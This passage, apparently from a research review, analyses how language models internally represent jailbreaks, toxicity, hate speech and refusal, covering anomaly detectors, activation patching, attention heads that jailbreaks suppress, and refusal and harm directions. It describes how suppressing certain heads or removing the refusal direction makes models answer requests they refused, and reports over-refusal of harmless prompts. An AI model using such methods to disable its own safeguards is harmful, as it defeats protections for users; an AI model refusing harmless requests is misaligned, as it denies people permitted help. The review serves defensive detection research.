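Language models can produce a reversal at one layer and not at another. Saghir applied the nearest-neighbor score to the token vectors before the first layer had processed them, and again at the last layer. After length matching, the AUROCs were:

| Type | Before the first layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.389 | 0.684 |
| Toxicity | 0.467 | 0.659 |
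| Spam | 0.442 | 0.939 |
| Hate speech | 0.585 | 0.530 |

Three of the four types start below chance and end well above it. The starting values for toxicity and spam are close enough to 0.5 that chance could explain them, but the one for jailbreaks probably isn't. Hate speech moves the other way and ends near chance. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different last-layer figures, including 0.925 for spam.)

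Among texts of similar length, the jailbreaks lay closer to the reference set than normal prompts did. Differences in length had hidden this reversal. Without length matching, the score before the first layer had an AUROC of 0.759, high enough to look like a useful detector. The separate embedding models described earlier also placed the jailbreaks closer, so the reversal isn't peculiar to one model's input vectors.

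These figures don't show whether a tighter spread is the cause. The center-and-spread formula applies to Mahalanobis distance, not to nearest neighbors. However, a compact group of texts in a crowded part of the reference set would get low scores from both methods.

A tighter spread is plausible for some collections. Normal requests to a chatbot range from computer code to love letters, while jailbreaks may reuse a few templates. The reversal would then depend partly on the reference set, and a narrower selection of normal texts might remove it. The model in this test is also small by current standards, and larger ones could represent these texts differently.

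### The direction also depends on the detector

In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence from a different kind of representation. They used eight embedding models, each of which turned a text into a single vector, and ran eight standard anomaly detectors on the vectors. They always counted a higher score as more anomalous. In most of their collections, about 3% of the texts were harmful.

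With OpenAI's largest embedding model of the three they tested, two of the detectors gave these AUROCs:

| Detector | Email spam | Text-message spam | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPOD, which looks for extreme values | 0.964 | 0.680 | 0.354 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.829 | 0.170 | 0.629 |

COPOD works very well on email spam but ranks hate speech backward. It also scores below 0.5 on hate speech with Llama, Qwen and the other two OpenAI models. The nearest-neighbor detector ranks hate speech in the right direction, though weakly, and ranks text-message spam almost completely backward. Both detectors used the same vectors, so neither the harm type nor the representation alone can explain the reversal.

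The way the detectors were fitted probably explains the spam result. Cao and colleagues fitted them on data that included the anomalies, and found that spam forms compact clusters. A spam message's nearest neighbors can therefore be other spam messages, which gives it a low anomaly score. Saghir used the same collection of text messages but a reference set containing only normal ones, and nearest neighbors scored 0.925. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the model and the use of length matching.

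For hate speech, Cao and colleagues suggest that the harmful texts are scattered among the normal ones and depend on context that the vectors miss. That would explain results near 0.5 but not 0.354, which requires hateful texts to look systematically more typical than normal ones. This could happen if the hateful texts were less spread out than the normal ones, but Cao and colleagues did not test that.

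### Consequences for an all-purpose anomaly detector

An unsupervised anomaly detector learns what normal text looks like and flags whatever is far from it, so it might catch harms nobody has labeled. Xiao and Fan (2025) point out in *Text-ADBench* that such methods rely on assumptions about the data, for example that anomalies lie in sparse regions, and that their performance depends on how well the data fit those assumptions. Hate speech seems to violate COPOD's assumption, and jailbreaks seem to violate the one behind the perplexity and energy scores, because these texts are harmful without being unusual in the way the score measures.

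COPOD has an AUROC of 0.964 on email spam but ranks hate speech backward. A builder who tested it only on spam might reasonably expect a weaker but still useful signal on other harms, and so miss this failure. Changing the threshold wouldn't correct it, because that doesn't change the ranking.

Reversing the distance score would raise hate speech detection from 0.354 to 0.646 but lower email spam detection from 0.964 to 0.036. Flagging both unusually close and unusually far texts would cover both cases, but the closest texts include many of the most ordinary ones, so false alarms would be a serious problem.

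Averages can also hide a backward ranking. COPOD's three results in the table average 0.666, which looks like moderate success even though one of the three rankings is backward. A test of a general detector therefore needs a separate result for each type of harm, with the score's direction fixed before anyone sees the labels.

A small labeled sample of each harm would be enough to estimate the direction, if the harm is already known and new examples behave like the sample. But a developer with those labels could train a linear classifier instead. On toxicity and hate speech, Saghir's classifier did better than trajectory distance would in either direction.

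## Attention heads and MLP neurons in jailbreaks and hate speech

A distance score can separate harmful texts from normal ones without showing which parts of the model produce the difference. If jailbreaks showed up mainly in attention heads and hate speech mainly in MLP neurons, that would be strong evidence for distinct traces, and a detector could identify each type from its own components. Saghir proposed roughly this division in April 2026, but the evidence for it is weak, and the October revision leaves it out. Other researchers have better evidence about attention heads in jailbreaks, but they did not compare jailbreaks with hate speech.

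### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another text, and then measures what changes. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, apply it to pairs of requests that differ in only a few words, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and one for a cake recipe. The procedure has four steps:

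1. Run the model on the harmless request, and store each component's output and the probabilities of the next token.
2. Run the model on the harmful request and store the next-token probabilities again.
3. Repeat the harmful run, but replace one component's output with the stored output from the harmless run.
4. Measure how much closer the new probabilities are to those of the harmless run.

With P for a set of next-token probabilities, the effect of a component is:

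effect = ‖P_harmful − P_harmless‖ − ‖P_patched − P_harmless‖

The bars add up the absolute differences over all tokens, which gives 0 for identical probabilities and at most 2. Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or an answer. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the harmful request and 0.1 and 0.9 for the harmless one, the gap is 1.6. If patching one MLP changes the harmful run to 0.5 and 0.5, the gap falls to 0.8, so the effect is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. A negative effect means that patching moved the output further from that of the harmless run.

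The result depends on everything that differs between the two texts. A text about a bomb and a text about a cake differ in topic as well as in harm, so some of the effect may come from the topic. A component can also matter without showing any effect. If two heads carry the same information and the model needs only one, replacing either one alone changes nothing.

### Attention and MLPs in Saghir's comparison

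Saghir patched 200 pairs of texts for each of the four types and measured how far each patch shifted the model's trajectory through the layers. Saghir did not measure whether the patches changed the model's answers. For jailbreaks, patching attention shifted the trajectory 1.61 times as much as patching the MLPs. For hate speech the ratio was 0.78, so the MLPs had the larger effect. The results for toxicity and spam were not significant.

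One plausible explanation for these ratios is that a jailbreak often contains instructions that change how the model treats a request elsewhere in the prompt, and only attention can connect those instructions to the request. A hateful tweet is short, and its meaning may depend more on individual words, which the MLPs process one position at a time.

However, the effect sizes in the same paper suggest the opposite ordering to the ratios. Attention leads on all four types, but its lead is smallest on jailbreaks, at 61%, compared with 68% for hate speech. These percentages match 17 and 19 of the model's 28 layers, so they probably count the layers in which attention had the larger effect.

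The two measures can disagree because an effect size usually divides an average by the variation around it. Suppose patching attention shifts the trajectory by 1.6 on average with a standard deviation of 2, while patching the MLPs shifts it by 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Attention has the larger average shift but the smaller effect size, 0.8 compared with 2.0. A few pairs with very large shifts could produce this pattern. Either measure is defensible, but if a contrast between jailbreaks and hate speech reverses when the measure changes, it is not well established.

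The statistical test also doesn't show whether jailbreaks differ from hate speech, because its p-value of 0.022 comes from comparing all the safety tasks as a group with tasks in which only the topic changes. Results for hate speech and spam differed between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen, and the paper's tables conflict on how many layers each component dominates.

Another problem is that Saghir's datasets don't contain harmless versions of the harmful texts, so a swap changes topic, style and source as well as harm. The jailbreaks are also much longer than the normal prompts, which could by itself increase the measured effect of attention.

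### Directive words and small differences in many neurons

To explain the attention result, Saghir examined individual heads and found five that attend more to directive words, which tell the model what to do, when the prompt is a jailbreak. This fits the idea that jailbreaks work through instructions, but jailbreaks also contain many more directive words. If these words made up 2% of a normal prompt and 6% of a jailbreak, a head that attended equally to every token would triple its attention to them regardless of their meaning.

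Saghir found that 10 to 21% of MLP neurons responded slightly differently to hateful and normal tweets. This suggests that the model's representation of hate speech is spread across many neurons, each making a small contribution.

Saghir examined heads only on jailbreaks and neurons only on hate speech, so these two analyses can't show that jailbreaks and hate speech leave different traces. Jailbreaks might also change 10 to 21% of the neurons, or more, and hateful tweets might also redirect a few heads.

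A simple signal along one direction in the residual stream can also cause small differences in a large share of the neurons. A neuron's input depends on w · h, where h is the residual stream vector and w is the neuron's list of weights. If hate speech moves h by a vector d, each neuron's input changes by w · d. In a space with many dimensions, this product is small for most neurons but rarely exactly zero. A larger sample of tweets would make more of these differences detectable.

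The October revision drops the patching, head and neuron results and keeps only the attention–MLP features of the distance score. These features still help on jailbreaks when the texts are matched more closely by length. Saghir now lists wording, the source of the texts and the model's behavior as possible reasons for differences between the types, without choosing among them.

### Late MLPs in plain harmful requests

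Ganguli and Moraffah patched six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and measured the effect on next-token output. Their results point to MLPs, since late MLPs had positive effects while most attention blocks had effects near zero. The harmful requests they used contained no jailbreaks, so this doesn't directly contradict an attention effect for jailbreaks.

The MLP effect was very small in the Llama models and much larger in the Qwen models. On a scale that runs to 2, it peaked at about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.15 in the two 7B Qwen models, but at 0.05 in the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B and 0.01 in its base version.

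Ganguli and Moraffah's conclusion that harmful answers come from failures in the MLPs, rather than in the way attention routes information, is too strong. An MLP processes each position separately, so when the harmful word is not the last token, its influence on the next token has to pass through attention in at least one layer. Several attention layers can carry the same information, so patching them one at a time may show almost no effect for any of them.

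Another result raises doubts about the patching itself. When the researchers replaced all of a layer's hidden states with those from the harmless run, the effects were near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last one. But everything after that layer depends only on those hidden states, so replacing them all should reproduce the harmless output exactly and give the largest possible effect at every layer. Pairs of unequal length could disturb this, but most of the pairs printed in the paper are nearly parallel. The researchers probably replaced something other than what the paper describes.

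The paper's most detailed analysis of a single pair is also hard to interpret. The model's most likely next token was "calor" before patching and a line break, "shelter" or "shell" afterwards, depending on the layer. Ganguli and Moraffah describe this as bypassing the safeguards, although none of these tokens looks like the start of a refusal or an answer.

### Whether harm depends on many neurons or a few

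Ganguli and Moraffah also patched small blocks of what they call neurons, which by their formula are entries in the MLP's output vector, not the neurons inside the MLP. No single block had a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as evidence that a very sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but the result fits at least as well with control spread over many blocks. If a few blocks had most of the control, patching one of them should have a visible effect, whereas if many blocks shared it, patching any one would have almost none.

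Neither Saghir's result nor this one settles how widely the model spreads a harm signal over its neurons. Recent work on neurons in general makes an explanation involving only a few of them more plausible. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues show that explaining a model's behavior takes about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder latents. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons mix too many concepts to be interpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues use their result to trace a model's computations directly through its MLP neurons.

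Their finding is not about hate speech, and it is compatible with small differences in 10 to 21% of the neurons, because a model may need far fewer neurons for a particular behavior than the number whose averages change. Saghir compared only averages, which doesn't show how many neurons the model needs for hate speech. To find that number, researchers would have to rank the neurons by their effect on the output and switch them off in increasingly large groups.

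Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found MLP neurons whose output vectors push the model toward toxic words. Training against toxicity left those vectors almost unchanged, but the model learned to avoid activating them. The study concerns toxic text that the model writes, so it is only indirect evidence about how a current model represents toxic text that it reads.

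### Sorting attention heads by how attacks change them

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), an oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICML, is the most detailed study of attention heads under jailbreaks. It compares the same heads on three sets of texts: ordinary instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and versions of those same requests in which a jailbreak succeeded. The requested harm therefore stays the same between the last two sets while the attack changes.

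The method starts from the refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers took this direction from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and traced it back through the heads' weights to the earlier layers. They then scored each head by how strongly its output at the end of the instruction pointed along its own version of the direction.

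To compare a head's scores on two sets of texts, they estimated a smooth curve for each set and computed the area that the two curves share:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

An overlap of 1 means the two sets have identical distributions of scores, and 0 means the distributions are completely separate. Yin and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.5. For two bell curves of equal width, that means the averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

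The sorting has two stages. A head passes the first if its scores on refused harmful requests overlap by less than 0.5 with its scores on ordinary instructions. The second stage compares its scores on refused requests with its scores on successful jailbreaks. If the overlap is above 0.5, the head counts as stable under attack. If it is lower, the head counts as suppressed when jailbreaks reduce its average score and as strengthened when they increase it.

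| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a successful jailbreak | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Stable under attack | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed by attack | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Strengthened by attack | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads are in the first four layers, while the strengthened heads are mainly in layers 5 to 12. The 70B model has a similar arrangement. When the researchers directly suppressed a few of the early heads, the models answered many requests they had previously refused. Suppressing random heads had much less effect.

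This supports the view that a jailbreak weakens some of the components that lead to refusal and leaves others active. It also agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests persists across the text of the request but mostly disappears where the answer begins.

### How much the head counts can support

The exact counts depend heavily on the cutoff. When Yin and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of suppressed heads in Llama-3-8B rose from 7 to 45, and strengthened heads rose from 8 to 51. They describe their main conclusions as stable over this range. That may be true of the overall pattern, but the count of 21 suppressed heads is mostly a result of the cutoff they chose. Moderate changes to how much they smoothed the curves had a smaller effect.

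The successful jailbreaks are also highly selected. The researchers began with about 10,000 attack samples per model and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. They report that 2 to 3% passed, although their counts give 3.8% for Llama-2-7B and 1.8% for Llama-3-8B. For the 70B model, the share was 0.4%. The heads they identified therefore reflect the rare attacks that worked on these models, pooled across several techniques that may work differently.

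Tracing the refusal direction back to the first layers involves large approximations as well. Yin and colleagues leave out the MLPs, because the MLPs' nonlinear step prevents an exact calculation, and ignore rescaling between layers. Their procedure follows only routes that pass through a head in every intervening layer, so it omits the direct route from an early head up the residual stream. The direct test on the early heads suggests that the traced directions still capture something important to refusal.

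Because the study left out the MLPs, it can't show whether attention matters more than MLPs in jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that MLPs hold 60 to 70% of a model's parameters. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that identified safety-specific neurons making up less than 1% of the parameters.

### What keeps the middle layers active

The plain-language summary of *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* attributes the persistent activity to continued recognition that the request is harmful. The results for individual tokens fit that explanation less well. Yin and colleagues divided each head's score into contributions from the original request and from the text the attack added. The request contributed little in both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The added text lowered the scores of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard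 deviations and raised those of the strengthened heads by about the same amount.

So the strengthened heads, which the paper calls "Safety-Aligned Heads", respond mainly to the wording of the attack. They may be detecting the attack type rather than the harm. A harmless request inside the same attack text, like the role-play about business meetings described earlier, would test this, but the three sets of texts don't include one. If the strengthened heads responded just as much to such a request, a detector based on them would flag harmless role-plays.

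The request may contribute little partly because the added text is long. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so longer added text leaves less weight for the request. The 80 and 43 heads that stayed stable under attack are probably better evidence for a lasting harm signal, because their scores on harmful requests differ from their scores on ordinary instructions with or without an attack.

The activity also persists only partially. In Llama-2-7B, the average strength of middle-layer activity fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 on successful jailbreaks, a drop of 44%. In Llama-3-8B, it fell by 28%. Removing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by a further 18% and 14%, respectively, so most of it must come from other parts of the model. This measure ignores the sign of the activity, so it can't distinguish a signal toward refusal from one against it.

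### A detector that reads the remaining signal

Yin and colleagues used the remaining activity to build a detector. It projects the outputs of many components onto the refusal direction, standardizes the results using ordinary instructions, and keeps the components whose values for harmful and ordinary texts overlap by less than 0.3. Its score is the average of the highest values among the components it keeps.

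The researchers call this method training-free because they don't adjust any model weights, but it needs labeled examples to choose the components and set the threshold. It is therefore closer to a simple probe than to an anomaly detector. Because the labels establish whether high or low values indicate harmful content, the method avoids the backward rankings that affect unsupervised distance scores.

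The detector also uses components other than the suppressed and strengthened heads. For Llama-3-8B, it selects 1,055 candidates and averages the top 875. The model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the candidates must include other outputs. For Gemma-2-27B, it averages only 38 of 952 candidates. If a detector can read a signal from hundreds of components, the signal is spread widely through the model, even if a few heads influence refusal unusually strongly.

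Yin and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and normal texts. For harmful texts, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals and with WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognize harmful prompts.

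| Test set | Llama-3-8B's own refusals | Detector on Llama-3-8B | Detector, range over seven models | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.837–0.943 | 0.978 |
| SALAD-Bench (attacks) | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.649–0.986 | 0.970 |
| HarmBench (attacks) | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.797–0.931 | 0.922 |
| ToxicChat | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.437–0.804 | 0.707 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.648–0.763 | 0.727 |

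The detector on Llama-3-8B averages 0.888 over all ten test sets, slightly above WildGuard's 0.880. This lead comes mainly from ToxicChat. The average also gives a lot of weight to SALAD-Bench, which supplies about 39% of the texts. WildGuard scores higher on all three attack sets, although the researchers present resistance to attacks as their detector's main strength.

In six of the seven models, the detector did worse on ToxicChat than on any of the attack sets. The exception is Llama-2-7B, where SALAD-Bench was the hardest of the four sets. Toxicity was also harder to detect in Saghir's comparison, so this is some further evidence that signals tied to refusal are better for detecting jailbreaks than toxic conversation. Scores on different test sets are only roughly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of harmful texts. Yin and colleagues describe every set as half harmful, which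 can't be exact for ToxicChat because it has an odd number of texts (5,083).

Llama-2-7B is one of the two models whose heads the researchers studied most closely. Its detector scored 0.880 on WildJailbreak attacks and 0.797 on HarmBench attacks, slightly below the 0.885 and 0.832 that the model achieved just by refusing. A detector that reads a persistent internal signal therefore won't necessarily catch more attacks than the model already refuses.

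False alarms are a more serious practical problem. On a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often mistake for harmful ones, the detector on Llama-3-8B correctly passed only 41.8%. The model itself, judged by its refusals, passed 32.9%, and two other training-free methods passed 29.0% and 5.3%.

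## Separate directions for kinds of harm and kinds of refusal

Yin and colleagues' detector scores every text along a single refusal direction. This can work for all harms only if the model represents them in roughly the same way. Research since 2024 suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that the directions for different harms overlap only partly. Estimates of the overlap vary widely with the method.

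### The single refusal direction

The idea that one direction is enough comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Removing the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

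This showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, but not that it was the only one. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions in positive amounts also belongs to the cone.

The 2024 result also left open what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

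### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused a question about the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

The researchers compared two token positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. One was the last token of the user's instruction. The other was among the few fixed tokens that chat software adds between the instruction and the model's reply. At each position, they computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless requests. They then measured which average the mismatched cases (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) resembled more.

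| Mismatched case | Resembles, at the end of the instruction | Resembles, just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answers | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

The activations group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

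The researchers also tested how each direction affects the model's judgment of harm. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the activations of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, Qwen2 began to answer "Certainly", so the push seems to have changed its judgment. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

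The test is more convincing for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. Pushing the model toward refusal may make it more likely to answer "No" regardless of how it judges the request, which could hide a change in that judgment. The researchers also applied the two pushes to different tokens, because the refusal direction had little effect when applied only to the instruction.

*HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that couples the two directions, on the reasoning that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing both before the model answers.

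### Directions for categories of harm

Zhao and colleagues then computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other categories' harmfulness directions, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The model's representation of harmfulness therefore seems to depend more on the type of harm than its representation of refusal does.

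To see whether these differences affect behavior, they took requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and pushed their activations in the harmless direction. They then measured how often Qwen2 judged the requests harmless:

| Source of the harmfulness direction | Judged harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
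| Political campaigning | 32% |

So only some pairs of categories are interchangeable in this test. The figures cover one model and one category of test requests, and each is the best result from any layer, so they are stronger evidence of a difference between categories than of its size.

### What an average direction can detect

A simple calculation shows what a detector loses by using one direction for several harms. Suppose seven harm types each have a direction of length 1, written u₁ to u₇, and every pair has a cosine of 0.6. Let m be their average. Its dot product with u₁ combines one perfect match with six partial ones:

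u₁ · m = (1 + 6 × 0.6) / 7 ≈ 0.657

The squared length of m is also 0.657, because it is the average of this same dot product over all seven directions. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u₁, m) = 0.657 / √0.657 ≈ 0.81

The average direction is therefore closer to each type's direction than those directions are to one another. But it misses the part of each type's direction that is perpendicular to it, which is about 34% of that direction's squared length.

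The effect on detection depends on how normal texts vary. Suppose they vary equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and texts of each harm type vary in the same way but lie 2 units further along that type's own direction. If all the scores follow bell curves, three possible readouts would perform as follows:

| Direction used by the detector | Cosine with the type's own direction | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
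|---|---|---|---|
| The type's own | 1 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Average of all seven | 0.81 | 0.87 | 24% |
| Another type's | 0.6 | 0.80 | 13% |

The average direction has nearly as high an AUROC as the harm type's own direction, but it detects about a third fewer harmful texts at a strict threshold. A single linear classifier trained on all the types would involve a similar trade-off.

The average direction is much worse at detecting an unusual type. If six of the directions still have cosines of 0.6 with each other but the seventh has a cosine of only 0.2 with each of them, the seventh's cosine with the average falls to 0.42. The average direction would then detect the seventh type with an AUROC of about 0.72 and catch about 7% of its texts at the same false-alarm rate.

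The calculation may also help explain why the average direction worked only 52% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test. The average of several different vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. In the example, adding m moves an activation only 66% as far along u₁ as adding u₁ does.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that takes a request's activation at the end of the instruction and checks whether it is closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version at first caught 21.5% of sexual content and 39.5% of hateful content. After the researchers added a few examples of the relevant type to the harmful average, it caught 94.1% and 91.9%. These figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't show whether false alarms also increased.

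The Llama-2 version did much better without the extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to that model's more similar category directions. But the Llama-2 detector may simply flag more texts, whether safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, it caught 72.7% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 64.7% of the safe ones.

### Fifty-five probes with nearly the same direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, used the same collection of harmful questions and found far more overlap. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a linear probe for each of the collection's 55 subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. In every layer but the second-to-last, a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe directions.

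This is a much stronger claim of similarity than it may seem. If n directions have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of c, the share that falls on the main axis is:

share = c + (1 − c) / n

With 55 directions, the main axis accounts for 95% only if the cosines between the directions are about 0.95. If the cosines were 0.6, the main axis would account for 61%, and it would take 49 axes to reach 95%.

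Several differences in method could explain the gap between the two studies. Shah and colleagues trained on the output of the attention step and used every token of each prompt, while Zhao and colleagues used the residual stream at a single token. Shah and colleagues compared only ten harmful prompts per subcategory with ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. With so few examples, the 55 probes could all easily learn the same general difference between the two collections.

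The words that most strongly activate the probes support that suspicion. Nine of the top ten words for weapons at layer 16, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", are also in the top ten for data theft at layer 19. Accuracy also fell from 90% on held-out text to 65% when the researchers combined the probes and tested them on a different set of harmful prompts and on school math problems.

Even if the 55 probes share a real harm direction, the model could still have other harm signals. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, trained new probes on what remained, and again got high accuracy. Training a probe produces one direction that works for its training data, not necessarily every direction that would.

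The shared direction does affect the model's behavior. Steering against it reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50%. But a direction can affect safety without encoding every difference between kinds of harm.

### Seven categories during training

Datasets could also differ in vocabulary, which would produce separate category directions even in a model that has no concept of harm. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) provide evidence on this by following the directions through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from the start of training to the finished chat model. For each version, they used 1,000 harmful prompts per category to compute directions for discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence.

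The seven directions never merged into one. Those for drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed fairly close together, privacy remained the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction when developers first trained the model to follow instructions, but the differences persisted in the finished model.

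However, some of this arrangement was already visible at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything, so that part can't reflect an understanding of harm. Pace and colleagues suggest that it comes from similarities in the prompts' wording or structure. The arrangement changed most in the first 100,000 training steps and was mostly stable afterward. The later pattern probably reflects both what the model learned and what was already in the dataset.

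The detection results show the same problem more clearly. AUROC was already very high near the start of training. After a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained model performed close to chance, as it should, on harmful and harmless prompts with matched sentence structure.

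Privacy is an outlier, perhaps because the model represents privacy violations differently from other harms, or perhaps just because the privacy prompts are easy to recognize by their wording. The same doubt applies to any cosine similarity between the directions for harm categories whose texts differ in vocabulary.

The directions did become useful for controlling the model as training progressed. Those from the earliest checkpoints mostly broke the finished model's output. Those from about step 100,000 onward changed its refusal rate predictably, and those from the final stages had much stronger effects. Pushing toward harmfulness could make the model refuse almost everything, while pushing away from it reduced refusals only modestly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, with harmfulness as one input to refusal.

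### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 types of refusal, each from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean they were the same direction.

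These typical values make the harm types look more different than they are. The table shows the hate speech direction compared with several others:

| Compared with refusals of hate speech | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.75 |
| Requests the model lacks the ability to fulfill | 0.50 |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 0.42 |
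| Incomplete requests | 0.42 |

The high values are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' average of 0.89 for refusal directions across harm categories. The biggest differences are between refusals over harmful or sensitive content and refusals for other reasons.

The source of the prompts matters too. The directions for hate speech and crime, both drawn from a collection called SorryBench, have a cosine of 0.92. Two directions for general safety refusals, drawn from different collections, have a cosine of only 0.66. So changing the dataset can alter a direction more than changing the type of harm. Random variation doesn't explain this, because directions from repeated samples of the same collection have average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99.

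Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions reflect only the topics of the prompts. They rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different type of refusal, computed a new direction and used it to steer Gemma. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced small increases of 4 to 7 out of 50, and two produced no shift toward the intended type. The reason for a refusal therefore affects the direction somewhat, but this test doesn't rule out a large role for wording.

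### How different directions can have the same effect

Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the steering strength they used for their main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones with every direction.

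That comparison is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because almost any two methods look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. The results at lower strengths are more informative. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless ones:

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Hate speech | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
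| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Requests the model lacks the ability to fulfill | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |

At equal strength, the directions have quite different effects. But the direction for treating the model as a person has almost the same effect at strength 60 as the crime direction has at strength 30. In both cases, the model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The directions seem to produce the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, though some need more strength to have the same effect.

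(There is a problem with the starting point. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the model would refuse half of each group without steering. Yet at the weakest setting in this test, it refused only 20 to 29% of harmless prompts. A push toward refusal shouldn't reduce over-refusal, so comparisons between directions are safer than the absolute figures.)

A small invented example reproduces this pattern. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the model refuses when the first one is high enough. The other two affect only the wording of the refusal. Let the two directions be:

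- crime: (0.91, 0.42, 0)
- treating the model as a person: (0.45, 0, 0.89)

The cosine between the two directions is 0.91 × 0.45, or about 0.41, which matches the measured value. Adding the crime direction at strength 30 raises the first number by about 27, as does adding the other direction at strength 60. The model therefore refuses equally often in both cases, although the directions are more than 65 degrees apart.

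Steering a model along different directions can change the kind of refusal it gives. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for treating it as a person, all the refusals they classified cited the model's limitations. With the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced safety refusals.

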